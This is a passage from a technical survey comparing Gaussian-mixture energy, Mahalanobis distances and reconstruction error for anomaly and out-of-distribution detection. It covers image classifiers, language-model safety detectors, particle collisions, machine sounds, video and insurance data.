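| TailedCore | 0.935 | 0.958 |

The density and reconstruction scores both performed worse on the rare products. SoftPatch removes the 15% of training patches that look most anomalous. This nearly eliminated the harm from contamination but also discarded most patches from the rare products. PatchCore kept those patches but also kept many of the defects.

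These figures probably understate the problem for an operator who uses one threshold for all products. Jung and colleagues computed AUROC separately for each product, so it measures only whether defects score higher than good items of the same product. If every image of a rare product scored 10 points higher, that product's AUROC would stay the same, but all its good items might exceed the threshold.

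TailedCore avoids this dilemma by assuming that images of rare products are free of defects, and that a rare product changes the whole image while a defect changes only part of it. It uses whole-image features to estimate how many training images show the same product, then restores the patches of rare products after the cleaning step. In tests of this selection, it missed 0.1% of the rare-product images and wrongly included 5% of the defective ones. A network monitor has no comparable way to distinguish rare normal inputs from anomalies unless someone supplies one.

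### Remedies for rare groups and their costs

Adding mixture components is the easiest remedy because it needs no labels. *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (2026) fits mixtures to normal product images and treats the resulting clusters as separate normal classes. When the method used a single class instead, AUROC fell from 0.970 to 0.922 for juice bottles and from 0.903 to 0.849 for cable connectors. To avoid splitting the data on chance patterns, the method rejects a split if the smallest cluster falls below a minimum share of the data, which the paper set between 5% and 15% in its tests. A legitimate group with 1% of the data would therefore not become a separate class. Removing the minimum would allow it to, but would also allow an attack cluster of the same size to be treated as normal.

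Apartsin and Aperstein's second score ignores component weights. In the three-group example, that score alone would give every group a false-alarm rate of 1%, whatever the number of latent dimensions. But if the rare component describes attacks, the detector accepts 99% of them.

A designer can also set a separate threshold for each component, so that each has the same false-alarm rate even if its codes are not Gaussian. But by the rule of Bates and colleagues, a rate of 1% requires at least 99 held-out normal inputs per component, so a designer needs about 9,900 held-out inputs in total to cover a component with 1% of the traffic. If the office backup runs twice a month and each run counts as one independent example, collecting 99 examples takes more than four years. A component made up of attacks would also get its own lenient threshold.

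Setting the threshold on the common group alone does not solve the problem. *Local Diagnostics of Learned Event Representations for Anomaly Detection at the HL-LHC* (2026), on particle collisions, trains its autoencoder only on the most common kind of background event and sets the acceptance rate on those events. It notes that the resulting detection rates do not apply at the same acceptance rate for the full mix of known processes. Physicists can simulate the rarer processes, so the paper fits a mixture model to all known processes and uses it to find where the flagged events lie.

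Labelled examples of the rare group supply the missing information. FairAD uses group labels to give the minority's reconstruction errors more weight, and adds a loss term that draws the two groups' codes together. Wu and colleagues assume that the network can fit only two of four subgroups, the normal inputs and anomalies of each group, and choose the weight so that fitting both sets of normal inputs reduces the loss most. The method needs a group label for every training input, which many operators do not record. The extra weight also applies to any unlabelled anomalies in the minority.

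A mixture can reduce the work of labelling. Its memberships show which training inputs belong to each small component, so an analyst can inspect a few connections from a suspicious cluster before deciding how to treat the whole cluster. If the connections are backups, the designer can keep the component and drop its weight penalty; if they are attacks, the designer can remove them and retrain. Reconstruction error does not group the inputs, so an analyst would first have to cluster them by other means. The mixture helps only if it has separated the cluster, and an analyst who checks only a few connections may miss attacks that share a component with legitimate traffic.

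## Tests on images and on the features of trained networks

The energy of a Gaussian mixture rarely beat reconstruction error on tabular data. Early tests on images, such as the one described next, still used an autoencoder. Most recent work instead fits Gaussians to the features of a network already trained to classify images.

### Reconstruction error plus latent distance

Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, tested a simple combined score on the handwritten digits of MNIST. For each digit, they trained autoencoders on images of that digit alone and treated the other nine digits as anomalies. They scored an image $x$ with code $z$ and reconstruction $\hat{x}$ by

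$$s(x) = \alpha \, d(z) + \beta \, \ell(x, \hat{x})$$

where $d$ is the Mahalanobis distance from the code to the mean of the training codes and $\ell$ is the reconstruction loss. The latent part is therefore a mixture with one component. Each weight is one divided by the standard deviation of its score on held-out normal images, so choosing the weights requires no anomalies.

| Normal digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
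|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code size | 8 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| AUROC, reconstruction error | 0.989 | 0.999 | 0.900 | 0.861 | 0.932 | 0.920 | 0.945 | 0.932 | 0.778 | 0.916 |
| AUROC, combined score | 0.991 | 0.998 | 0.918 | 0.912 | 0.960 | 0.802 | 0.956 | 0.956 | 0.836 | 0.946 |

The latent distance helped on eight digits and hurt on two. The comparison favors reconstruction error, because each digit's code size is the one that worked best for reconstruction error. The large loss on the digit 5 came with a code of only two numbers. The codes of other digits probably fell among those of the 5s, so the latent distance added mostly noise.

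The benefit depends strongly on the width of the code. With 2 as the normal digit, the results were:

| Code size | AUROC, reconstruction error | AUROC, combined score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.872 | 0.820 |
| 8 | 0.810 | 0.929 |
| 64 | 0.696 | 0.937 |
| 512 | 0.691 | 0.662 |

A wider code lets the autoencoder reconstruct other digits, as the theory predicts, and the latent distance then detects many of the digits that reconstruction error misses. At 512 dimensions the combined score fails too. The training set contains only about 5,000 images of each digit, which may be too few to estimate a covariance matrix with over 130,000 distinct entries. Across these sizes, the best combined result (0.937) is higher than the best result for reconstruction error (0.872), but someone without labelled anomalies would not know which size to choose.

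### One Gaussian per class

An image classifier ends in a linear layer. The layers before it turn the image into a feature vector $z$, and the linear layer computes one raw score, or logit, for each class. These features can replace an autoencoder's code. The training labels divide the images into groups, so each class can have its own mixture component, fitted without EM.

Lee, Lee, Lee and Shin introduced this approach in 2018. They used a single covariance matrix for all classes and scored an image by its squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean:

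$$s(x) = \min_k \, (z-\mu_k)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu_k)$$

Because the classes share $\Sigma$, the log-determinant in the mixture energy is the same for all of them. If the classes are also equally common and well separated, the energy is half this distance plus a constant, and the two scores rank images almost identically.

Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (Mukhoti and co-workers, 2023) instead gives each class its own covariance and uses the mixture density as the score. It requires changes to the classifier's training, including spectral normalisation, which limits how far each layer can stretch the differences between inputs. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) say that such mixtures have worked on small data sets, but not yet when added to existing classifiers for ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. One likely obstacle is the number of parameters.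 With 1,024 features, each class covariance has 524,800 distinct entries, which must be estimated from only about 1,280 ImageNet training images, whereas a shared covariance can be estimated from the images of all classes.

### Why the length of the feature vector matters

The Mahalanobis score works very well with some ImageNet classifiers and badly with others that classify equally well. Müller and Hein traced much of this difference to the length of the feature vectors. If the features of a class followed a Gaussian in 1,024 dimensions, nearly all of them would have about the same length, for the same reason that Gaussian codes lie in a thin shell. In the classifiers where the score did badly, feature lengths varied far more than that, both within classes and between them.

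When feature lengths vary between classes, a shared covariance fits few classes well because it is too wide for those with short features and too narrow for those with long ones. In SwinV2-B, one of the failing classifiers, images with long features got high anomaly scores and images with short features got low ones, whether or not they belonged to a known class. Even plain black or single-colour images often passed as normal, because their weak activations produce short features.

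Müller and Hein's remedy, Mahalanobis++, divides every feature vector by its length, both before estimating the means and covariance and when scoring a test image. They tested it on 44 ImageNet classifiers with five sets of out-of-distribution images. The table shows the share of out-of-distribution images that each score missed when its threshold flagged 5% of normal images, averaged over the five sets. The score in the first row, logit energy, is computed from the classifier's outputs and explained in the next part of this section.

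| Score | SwinV2-B | ViT-B16, "augreg" training | ResNet-50 | Average of 44 classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit energy | 35.5% | 33.7% | 95.9% | 53.0% |
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 40.0% | 54.3% | 67.8% | 48.9% |
| Mahalanobis | 41.6% | 25.7% | 49.5% | 42.5% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 26.7% | 28.3% | 52.0% | 34.9% |

Normalisation helped 41 of the 44 classifiers. The second and third columns show two of the exceptions. The features of the ViT already had stable lengths, so normalisation discarded information without improving the fit. Normalisation hides any anomaly whose features differ from those of normal images only in length.

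The method also spread false alarms more evenly across classes. The normal images that SwinV2-B's detector wrongly flagged came from 634 of the 1,000 classes without normalisation and 728 with it. If every class had the same false-alarm rate, that many false alarms would come from about 900 classes, so some classes still get more than their share.

A few unusual training images can also distort distance scores. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, limit each coordinate of the stored training features to a band around its mean. With this limit on a ResNet-50's features, the share of plant and animal photographs that nearest-neighbour distance missed fell by 5.65 percentage points.

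### Two scores called energy

In 2020, Liu, Wang, Owens and Li proposed a different score for classifiers and also called it energy. It uses only the logits $f_k(z)$:

$$E_{\text{logit}}(z) = -\log \sum_k \exp f_k(z)$$

It resembles the energy of a Gaussian mixture, and with a shared covariance there is an exact relation between the two. Expanding the square in each component's exponent gives

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}(z-\mu_k)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_k) = \mu_k^\top\Sigma^{-1}z - \tfrac{1}{2}\mu_k^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_k - \tfrac{1}{2}z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z$$

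The last term is the same for every class. We can collect the others, together with the log of the class weight $\phi_k$, into a function that is linear in $z$:

$$f_k(z) = \mu_k^\top\Sigma^{-1}z - \tfrac{1}{2}\mu_k^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_k + \log\phi_k$$

Moving the common term out of the sum in the mixture energy leaves

$$E(z) = E_{\text{logit}}(z) + \tfrac{1}{2}z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z + \tfrac{1}{2}\log|2\pi\Sigma|$$

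A linear output layer with these $f_k$ as its logits would give each class the same probability as the mixture does. The two energies still differ by a quadratic term that grows with distance from the origin.

In the four-point example, the two clusters at 3 and −3, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, have logits $12z - 18 - \log 2$ and $-12z - 18 - \log 2$.

| Feature | Logit energy | Quadratic term | Mixture energy |
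|---|---|---|---|
| 3, centre of a class | −17.3 | 18 | 0.9 |
| 0, between the classes | 18.0 | 0 | 18.2 |
| 10, beyond the classes | −101.3 | 200 | 98.9 |

The constant adds 0.2 to each mixture energy. Both scores flag the point between the classes. Logit energy ranks the point at 10 as far more normal than the centre of a class, because one logit keeps growing as a point moves away from the boundary.

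Training does not push a classifier to include the missing term, because the loss depends only on the class probabilities, which stay the same when the same quantity is added to every logit. A linear output layer also could not produce a quadratic term. The logits of a real classifier need not match the $f_k$ above either, since they are trained to separate the classes rather than to describe how the features spread.

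The two scores can therefore fail on opposite inputs. Features near the origin produce small logits and so a fairly high logit energy, whereas SwinV2-B's unnormalised Mahalanobis score treated short features as normal. Normalising the features limits how far the quadratic term can vary. If all features have length 1 and the covariance is the same in every direction, the term is constant and the two energies rank images identically. Otherwise the rankings can differ, because the quadratic term is larger in directions where normal features vary little.

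### Reconstruction error on features

Reconstruction error can also use features instead of pixels. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Frustratingly Easy Feature Reconstruction for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, propose a method called ClaFR that needs no training images, only the classifier's own weights. A singular value decomposition of the output layer's weight matrix finds the directions in feature space that most affect the logits. The method keeps the leading directions, whose singular values add up to about 90% of the total, as the columns of a matrix $U$. It then scales each feature vector to length 1, projects it onto these directions and measures what is lost:

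$$\|z - UU^\top z\|^2 = 1 - \|U^\top z\|^2$$

For normal images, a small part of the feature vector lies outside these directions. Wang and colleagues expect this part to be larger for images unlike the training data. It barely affects logit energy, and it does not change the logits if it is perpendicular to every class's weights. Feature reconstruction error therefore complements logit energy, much as an autoencoder's reconstruction error complements latent-only energy.

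The next table gives AUROC for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, with five sets of out-of-distribution images. SSD also uses the Mahalanobis distance, but on normalised features.

| Out-of-distribution images | Mahalanobis | SSD | Logit energy | ClaFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUN (scenes) | 0.369 | 0.888 | 0.889 | 0.901 |
| iNaturalist (plants and animals) | 0.433 | 0.923 | 0.942 | 0.954 |
| Places (scenes) | 0.857 | 0.849 | 0.827 | 0.866 |
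| Textures | 0.706 | 0.901 | 0.889 | 0.957 |
| ImageNet-O (objects of other kinds) | 0.712 | 0.775 | 0.704 | 0.784 |

ClaFR has the highest AUROC in every row, but its lead over SSD is much smaller than its lead over the ordinary Mahalanobis score. Reconstruction is therefore probably not the main reason ClaFR outperforms the Mahalanobis score. ClaFR normalises its features, and the Mahalanobis baseline apparently does not. Wang and colleagues did not compare ClaFR with Mahalanobis++.

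These results also conflict with Müller and Hein's. On their ResNet-50, the Mahalanobis distance worked better than almost any other score, and logit energy missed 95.9% of the out-of-distribution images. In the table above, logit energy does well and the Mahalanobis distance falls below chance on two sets. Both experiments used the same architecture and normal images, so the difference must come from how the networks were trained or how the scores were implemented.

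The ViM method combines the two kinds of evidence. It measures the size of the part of a feature vector that lies outside the main directions of normal features, then appends that size to the logits as if it were the logit of one more class. This is roughly a classifier's version of joint energy. On Müller and Hein's 44 classifiers, ViM missed 41.9% of out-of-distribution images on average, clearly fewer than logit energy did but more than Mahalanobis++ did.

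The broadest of these comparisons is by Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*. They tested 22 scores with classifiers trained on four small-image data sets, including CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain photographs of 10 and 100 kinds of object. Instead of AUROC, they mainly used the risk of accepting an image that the classifier gets wrong or that is out-of-distribution, averaged over every possible cut-off in a ranking of all images by confidence. For each condition, they report the group of leading scores that had no statistically significant differences between them.

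The best scores depended on the network. On VGG-13, a convolutional network trained from scratch, logit energy and the largest logit did best when the out-of-distribution images resembled the normal ones. As the images became less similar, scores based on the angles and distances between features and classes did better. On a vision transformer pre-trained on other images, reconstruction scores did best. For moderately different images, the reconstruction error of kernel PCA, a nonlinear form of principal component analysis, was among the best scores on three of the four data sets.

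Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier link this to how tightly each class's features cluster. The classes had nearly collapsed to points aligned with the classifier's weights in their VGG-13 networks, but not in the transformers. Distance to a class centre describes collapsed classes well. A reconstruction score is less affected when classes spread out along several directions, because it measures departures from those directions.

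Mahalanobis++ beat the plain Mahalanobis score in 93% of the comparisons on VGG-13 and 61% of those on the transformer, but it was rarely in the leading group on these small images. In an additional test on ImageNet, it was the best score in 34% of cases, more than any other score, while the plain version was best in 6%. The advantage of normalised Gaussian scores may therefore be limited to large classifiers with many classes.

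### Densities of pixels and densities of features

A density model can also work directly on pixels, which avoids losing information in an encoder. But *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick et al., 2019) reported that image generators can assign higher likelihoods to out-of-distribution images than to the images they were trained on. In the best-known example, a generator trained on CIFAR-10 photographs assigned higher likelihoods to SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

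Even a perfect density model can do this. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. Suppose that in normal images these are independent Gaussian values with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that in smoother, out-of-distribution images their standard deviation is 0.5. Apart from a constant, the energy is half the sum of the squares. It averages 1,536 for normal images, with a standard deviation of 39, and 384 for the smoother ones, so the smooth images all score as more normal than the normal images. The same thing happens with codes near the centre of a Gaussian. In this case, a typicality test would detect the smooth images.

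Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, asked whether the problem lies in density itself or in using pixels. They fitted several density models to the 512 features of ResNet-18 classifiers. The most powerful was a diffusion model, which learns to remove added noise from the features. Running its learned steps in the direction of more noise turns a feature vector into Gaussian noise, and the vector's density can be computed along the way.

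The table gives AUROC on the same features. "Near" sets contain images similar to the normal ones, such as CIFAR-100 when CIFAR-10 is normal, and "far" sets contain less similar ones, such as textures or digits. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class version of ImageNet. The fourth row is a variant of the class-conditional Mahalanobis score that subtracts the distance under one Gaussian fitted to all classes together.

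| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet-200, near | ImageNet-200, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixture, diagonal covariances | 0.629 | 0.648 | 0.636 | 0.751 | 0.649 | 0.658 |
| Single Gaussian, diagonal covariance | 0.692 | 0.754 | 0.705 | 0.672 | 0.709 | 0.772 |
| Diffusion model | 0.873 | 0.917 | 0.762 | 0.794 | 0.522 | 0.638 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.898 | 0.922 | 0.802 | 0.829 | 0.826 | 0.881 |
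| Distance to nearest neighbours | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.802 | 0.824 | 0.816 | 0.932 |

With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, the diffusion model separated images of house numbers from normal images with an AUROC of 0.933. This pair of datasets is the best-known failure of densities fitted to pixels, and the failure disappears when the density is fitted to features. But the classifier's training had already arranged these features by class, so the encoder is partly responsible for the result.

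Järve and colleagues conclude that better density estimators are better at detecting anomalous inputs, except on ImageNet-200, where the diffusion model performed close to chance on the near sets. They suspect that the model was too small for 200 classes. Their Gaussian results fit the conclusion less well. The mixture had a lower AUROC than the single Gaussian in five of the six columns, even though a mixture can describe the features at least as well and they tuned the number of components on held-out data, which gave between 20 and 50.

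Gaussian models of features can do better than the mixture did. Relative Mahalanobis also uses Gaussians, and it did about as well as the nearest-neighbour distance in most columns. Unlike the mixture, it uses class labels, a full covariance matrix and a comparison with a background Gaussian. The full matrix probably matters a great deal, because the mixture's diagonal components ignore correlations between the 512 features. Another option is to reduce the number of features before fitting a mixture. *Act, Think or Abstain* (2026) does this for a robot's control model by keeping 64 principal components.

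The diffusion model took more than three hours to train on a graphics processor for each CIFAR data set, whereas the mixture took about a minute on a laptop. Relative Mahalanobis, which needs only means and covariances, did better than the diffusion model in all six columns.

### Do these detectors answer the wrong question?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, reject the whole approach. A distance or density score on a classifier's features measures whether those features are unusual, but an operator wants to know whether the input came from a different distribution. Li and colleagues argue that the answers to these two questions can differ, and that no new scoring formula will fix this.

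The first is that a classifier learns only what it needs to tell its own classes apart. They trained a ResNet-18 on the airplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10 and then tested it on dogs. Separating cats from vehicles does not require learning what distinguishes cats from dogs, and the features of the two animals largely overlapped. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537 on the dogs, barely above chance.

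To estimate how much error such overlap causes, they trained a linear classifier to separate normal from out-of-distribution images using features from four ImageNet networks. Even though it was trained on the anomalies, the classifier could not fully separate the harder sets. They call the remaining error irreducible for any method based on features. That goes slightly too far, because their classifier is linear, while a Mahalanobis score has curved boundaries, which can sometimes separate groups that a flat boundary cannot. The linear test may therefore overstate the amount of overlap, although the dogs show that some exists.

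The second reason is that most features are irrelevant to any particular anomaly. Suppose anomalies differ from normal inputs by four standard deviations in one feature and not at all in the others. The Mahalanobis distance computed from that feature alone has an AUROC of 0.995. Adding 31 irrelevant features lowers the AUROC to about 0.88, and adding 511 lowers it to about 0.64, because random variation in the added features obscures the difference.

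Li and colleagues found the same effect in real networks. They applied principal component analysis to normal and out-of-distribution features together and kept the number of components that gave the best AUROC. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the selection used the anomalies, so a designer who does not know what the anomalies will look like cannot make it. Components chosen for one set of images also made detection worse on others.

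Other results from the same period weaken the critique without refuting it. Müller and Hein's normalisation cut the average share of out-of-distribution images missed from 42.5% to 34.9% using only normal data, so the choice of formula still matters. Broader training also helps. With Mahalanobis++, their ConvNeXtV2-L classifier missed 36.2% of out-of-distribution images when trained only on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and 18.8% when first trained on a collection with about 21,000. This fits the overlap argument, since a network that has learned more distinctions is less likely to confuse a new class with an old one. Some of the supposedly new classes may also have appeared in the larger collection, which would make the 18.8% figure too favourable.

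Järve and colleagues are more optimistic about density. They conjecture, without proof, that some transformation of the feature space can always make anomalies spread uniformly, which is what using density alone assumes. Even if true, this would not help with the dogs, because no transformation can separate two images that have the same features.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier use the geometry of a network's normal features to predict which scores will suit it, without any out-of-distribution images. A rule learned on VGG-13 networks and applied to ResNet-18 networks left a gap to the best possible choice that was 55% to 80% smaller than with the strongest single score. On 47 ImageNet classifiers, however, a random shortlist of the same length did about as well as the rule's, so the rule does not yet remove the need to know something about the anomalies.

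The critique applies most directly to classifiers with few classes. An autoencoder may retain differences between cats and dogs that a classifier drops, but its codes still contain many features irrelevant to a given anomaly. Li and colleagues also conclude that density models and generators trained without labels have fundamental limitations of their own.

### Activations of language models

Researchers have begun to apply the same scores to language models. As a model processes a prompt, each layer produces a vector of up to several thousand numbers, called activations. A detector fitted to the activations of safe prompts could flag harmful requests or new kinds of attack without examples of them.

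*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) computes the Mahalanobis distance from the mean activations of a trusted data set, separately for each layer. It also tries the local outlier factor and a version of the Mahalanobis distance with a diagonal covariance.

In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) compared distance and reconstruction scores on six language models. They first pass the activations through a sparse autoencoder. Unlike the autoencoders described so far, this one has a code wider than its input, for example 16,384 numbers for 4,096 activations. A penalty keeps most of the code at zero, so only about 100 numbers are active for any one prompt. This sparsity prevents the autoencoder from simply copying its input, as the narrow code does in the earlier autoencoders.

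Both of their detectors group the codes of safe prompts with k-means. The distance detector keeps only the numbers in each code that are most often active and measures how far a new prompt's code is from the nearest group's centre. The reconstruction detector selects a subset of the code for each group, adjusts the autoencoder slightly to that group, and scores a prompt by the error in rebuilding its activations. The table gives AUROC, averaged over five runs. The last column shows results for a linear classifier trained with labelled unsafe prompts.

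| Language model | Mahalanobis | Distance to group centre | Reconstruction error | Trained with unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 0.892 | 0.914 | 0.896 | 0.993 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 0.913 | 0.937 | 0.912 | 0.972 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.914 | 0.915 | 0.917 | 0.993 |
| GPT-oss 20B | 0.843 | 0.900 | 0.919 | 0.990 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.901 | 0.856 | 0.904 | 0.983 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.756 | 0.762 | 0.794 | 0.982 |

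Reconstruction error and the plain Mahalanobis distance differ by less than 0.005 on four of the six models, and reconstruction error is clearly better on the other two. The reconstruction detector also uses groups and a sparse code, so the differences cannot be attributed to the type of score alone. The distance to a group centre performs less consistently, ranking best of the three on LLaMA3 and worst on Gemma 4.

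All three perform much worse than the classifier trained with unsafe prompts. The classifier's high AUROC shows that the activations contain enough information to recognise unsafe prompts, so overlapping features are not the main obstacle. Irrelevant features, the second problem that Li and colleagues describe, probably affect the detectors trained on safe prompts alone more.

Chen and colleagues narrowed the gap with a small amount of labelled data. They noticed that unsafe prompts concentrate in a few of the groups, so using one threshold for all groups is inefficient. Using unsafe examples that made up about 1% of the data, they rescaled and shifted the scores separately for each group, and they report near-optimal performance. The adjustment is based only on the kinds of unsafe prompt in that sample, so it would not improve detection of a new kind of attack that falls in a different group.

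## Studies in applied domains

Researchers have applied mixture energy to particle collisions, machine sounds, surveillance video, insurance claims and robot control. Most of these studies compare complete detectors that differ in encoder and tuning as well as in score, so a better result often has several possible causes.

### Simulated particle collisions

Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider look for collisions that the Standard Model, the established theory of particles, does not predict. In *The Dark Machines Anomaly Score Challenge*, Aarrestad, van Beekveld and colleagues (2021) compared more than 1,000 versions of 16 detection methods on simulated collisions. They trained the detectors only on Standard Model events (the background) and took the anomalies (the signals) from simulations of hypothetical particles.

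The challenge's main measure is the factor by which a detector increases a signal's statistical significance. This factor is $\epsilon_S/\sqrt{\epsilon_B}$ for a threshold that keeps a share $\epsilon_S$ of the signal and a share $\epsilon_B$ of the background. The square root appears because chance fluctuations in a count grow with its square root. Keeping 2.31% of the signal and 0.01% of the background gives a factor of 2.31. A factor below 1 means that the detector makes the signal harder to find. For each signal, the challenge used the best factor over three background levels and up to four selections of events.

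| Detector, on the open data | Worst signal | Median signal | Best signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAGMM, two selected versions | 0.00 | 2.31 | 6.51 |
| Plain autoencoder | 0.20 | 0.98 | 39.60 |

DAGMM looks better on the median signal, but Aarrestad and colleagues had chosen these two DAGMM versions from 384 by their results on these same signals. When they tested the selected detectors on a second data set with hidden labels, DAGMM did badly on the worst, median and best signals. The autoencoder had the highest factor of any detector on its worst signal and a fairly good median. They suspect that the large scan had fitted DAGMM's settings to the signals in the first data set.

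Reconstruction error did better in the hidden-label test, which is the better evidence, but the two detectors had different networks. Eight detectors had a median factor above 2 on both data sets, and none used a Gaussian mixture. Six of them included a normalising flow, a more flexible density model, fitted to the event measurements rather than to an autoencoder's codes. Density estimates were therefore useful in this task, although DAGMM's were not.

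In an earlier study, *Combining outlier analysis algorithms to identify new physics at the LHC*, van Beekveld, Caron and colleagues (2020) trained a variational autoencoder with a 13-dimensional code and fitted a Gaussian mixture and other detectors to its codes, so they could compare the mixture density with the reconstruction error from the same network. The Dark Machines challenge included this approach with several code sizes. To combine the scores, the challenge put them on one scale by replacing each with the share of background events that score higher. These latent-space detectors improved a few signals greatly, but none had a median factor above 2. Aarrestad and colleagues discuss them as a group, so it is unclear from their account whether the mixture or the reconstruction error did better.

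### Sounds of industrial fans

The mixture did much better on recorded machine sounds. In *Deep Autoencoding GMM-Based Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Acoustic Signals*, Purohit, Tanabe and colleagues (2020) recorded six industrial fans for about ten minutes each, with a microphone 50 cm away. They trained on normal sound and tested on all the abnormal segments and an equal number of normal ones.

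| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Autoencoder, reconstruction error | 0.66 |
| Mixture fitted directly to the sound features | 0.77 |
| Mixture fitted to principal components | 0.69 |
| Mixture fitted to the autoencoder's codes, two-stage | 0.79 |
| DAGMM with tuned settings | 0.96 |

The first and fourth rows are the closest to a fair comparison, because both methods use an autoencoder trained only to reconstruct. The mixture raised AUROC by 0.13. Most of that gain did not require the autoencoder, since a mixture fitted directly to the sound features reached 0.77.

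DAGMM's further lead is harder to interpret. Purohit and colleagues found that its accuracy depended strongly on the number of components and the size of the code, so they chose both using normal data. They chose the number of components with the gap statistic, which compares the spread within clusters with the spread expected from uniformly distributed data. The bend in its curve gave four components for the six fans, because similar fans sound alike. For the code size, they used the bend in the cumulative variance of the principal components.

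The results table does not include DAGMM with untuned settings, so it does not show how much this procedure contributed. The baseline mixtures used diagonal covariances, whereas DAGMM's energy formula uses full ones, and DAGMM also received a reconstruction-error feature. Any of these differences could account for part of the gap between 0.79 and 0.96. The study used only six fans, so the result may not carry over to other machines.

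In a second acoustic study, *Acoustic Anomaly Detection via Latent Regularized Gaussian Mixture Generative Adversarial Networks*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2020) used the mixture energy only to train the encoder. They mixed recordings of gunshots, crying babies and breaking glass into everyday background sound, then scored each clip by how well a second encoder recovered the clip's code from its reconstruction. Adding the energy term to the training loss raised AUROC by 0.01 to 0.02 in each of five settings. They did not test whether the energy would have been a better anomaly score.

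### Surveillance video

In *Video Anomaly Detection and Localization via Gaussian Mixture Fully Convolutional Variational Autoencoder*, Fan, Wen and colleagues (2018) scored footage from fixed cameras over walkways. Pedestrians counted as normal, and the anomalies included bicycles, skaters and small cars. Two variational autoencoders, one for appearance and one for motion, learned codes that follow a Gaussian mixture. They divided each frame into 150 patches and averaged the appearance and motion energies for each patch.

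The number of components had a very large effect on AUROC, measured by frame:

| Components | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First walkway | 0.685 | 0.779 | 0.841 | 0.949 | 0.949 |
| Second walkway | 0.637 | 0.704 | 0.793 | 0.917 | 0.922 |

This fits the earlier point that a mixture with too few components gives high density to empty regions. Detection stopped improving at about 20 components on both walkways.

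An earlier convolutional autoencoder, which used reconstruction error as its anomaly score, had an AUROC of 0.810 on the first walkway and 0.900 on the second, so the mixture needed about ten components to beat it on the first. The comparison is not controlled, because Fan and colleagues copied the baseline figures from another paper and did not report the reconstruction error of their own networks, even though those networks have decoders. They also compared different numbers of components on the labelled test footage, which favours their method. The anomalies were real events recorded on camera.

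Locating the anomalies was harder than detecting the frames that contained them. When a correct alarm also had to cover more than 40% of the anomalous region, AUROC on the first walkway fell to 0.714. (The paper's text gives 0.914, but it also puts the best competing method, at 0.731, ahead by 0.017, so the lower figure in its tables must be right.)

### Insurance claims

*Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Auditing Data and Impact of Categorical Encodings* also compared DAGMM with RSRAE, a deep autoencoder scored by reconstruction error. RSRAE had the higher AUROC in 11 of 12 combinations of data set and encoding, by 0.03 on average. Its AUROC ranged only from 0.48 to 0.58, so neither detector would be much use to an auditor.

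The two smaller data sets contain existing insurance claims, and their labels may be hard to predict from the recorded attributes. On one of them, even classifiers trained with labels reached only 0.50 to 0.51, so a detector's failure there is weak evidence that its anomaly score is poor.

The third and largest set is synthetic, and its anomalies should be easier to find. Every tenth repair cost lies three to six standard deviations from the mean, and absurd entries such as a registration year of 3010 replace missing values. A random forest, a classifier built from many decision trees, reached 0.987 when trained with labels. DAGMM scored between 0.49 and 0.51, and RSRAE between 0.53 and 0.55. Contamination is a likely reason, since 21% of the records are anomalous and those in the training set were not removed. The comparison slightly favours reconstruction error, but the two methods use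 different networks, and the anomalies follow a fixed pattern that few fraudsters would use.

### Industrial plants and network traffic

Apartsin and Aperstein argue that mixture energy is most useful for faults in which each sensor reading is ordinary but the combination is improbable. A pump running at full power with its outlet valve closed would be an example. To separate these faults from easy ones, they use a simple detector that checks whether each channel stays within its normal range, and the faults it misses form the difficult subset. They describe many of these as "reconstructable-but-improbable", because an autoencoder can rebuild the combination even though it rarely occurs.

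Under the earlier theory, reconstruction error should miss the fault when the decoder can combine patterns from several operating states. If the code is narrow enough to enforce the usual relation between pump and valve, reconstruction error should detect the fault too. The comparison is only partly controlled because the baseline autoencoder received the same features, computed over time windows, but was a different network from the one that supplied the mixture's codes. Apartsin and Aperstein expect newer reconstruction detectors to miss these faults as well, but leave that test to future work.

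In network security, *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in NSL-KDD Using β-VAE* (2026) compares reconstruction error with a latent distance instead of a mixture energy. It computes both scores from the same kind of variational autoencoder and reports comparable detection on recorded benchmark traffic. The choice between latent position and reconstruction error may therefore matter less when the encoder is held constant than comparisons of complete detectors suggest.

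### Robot control

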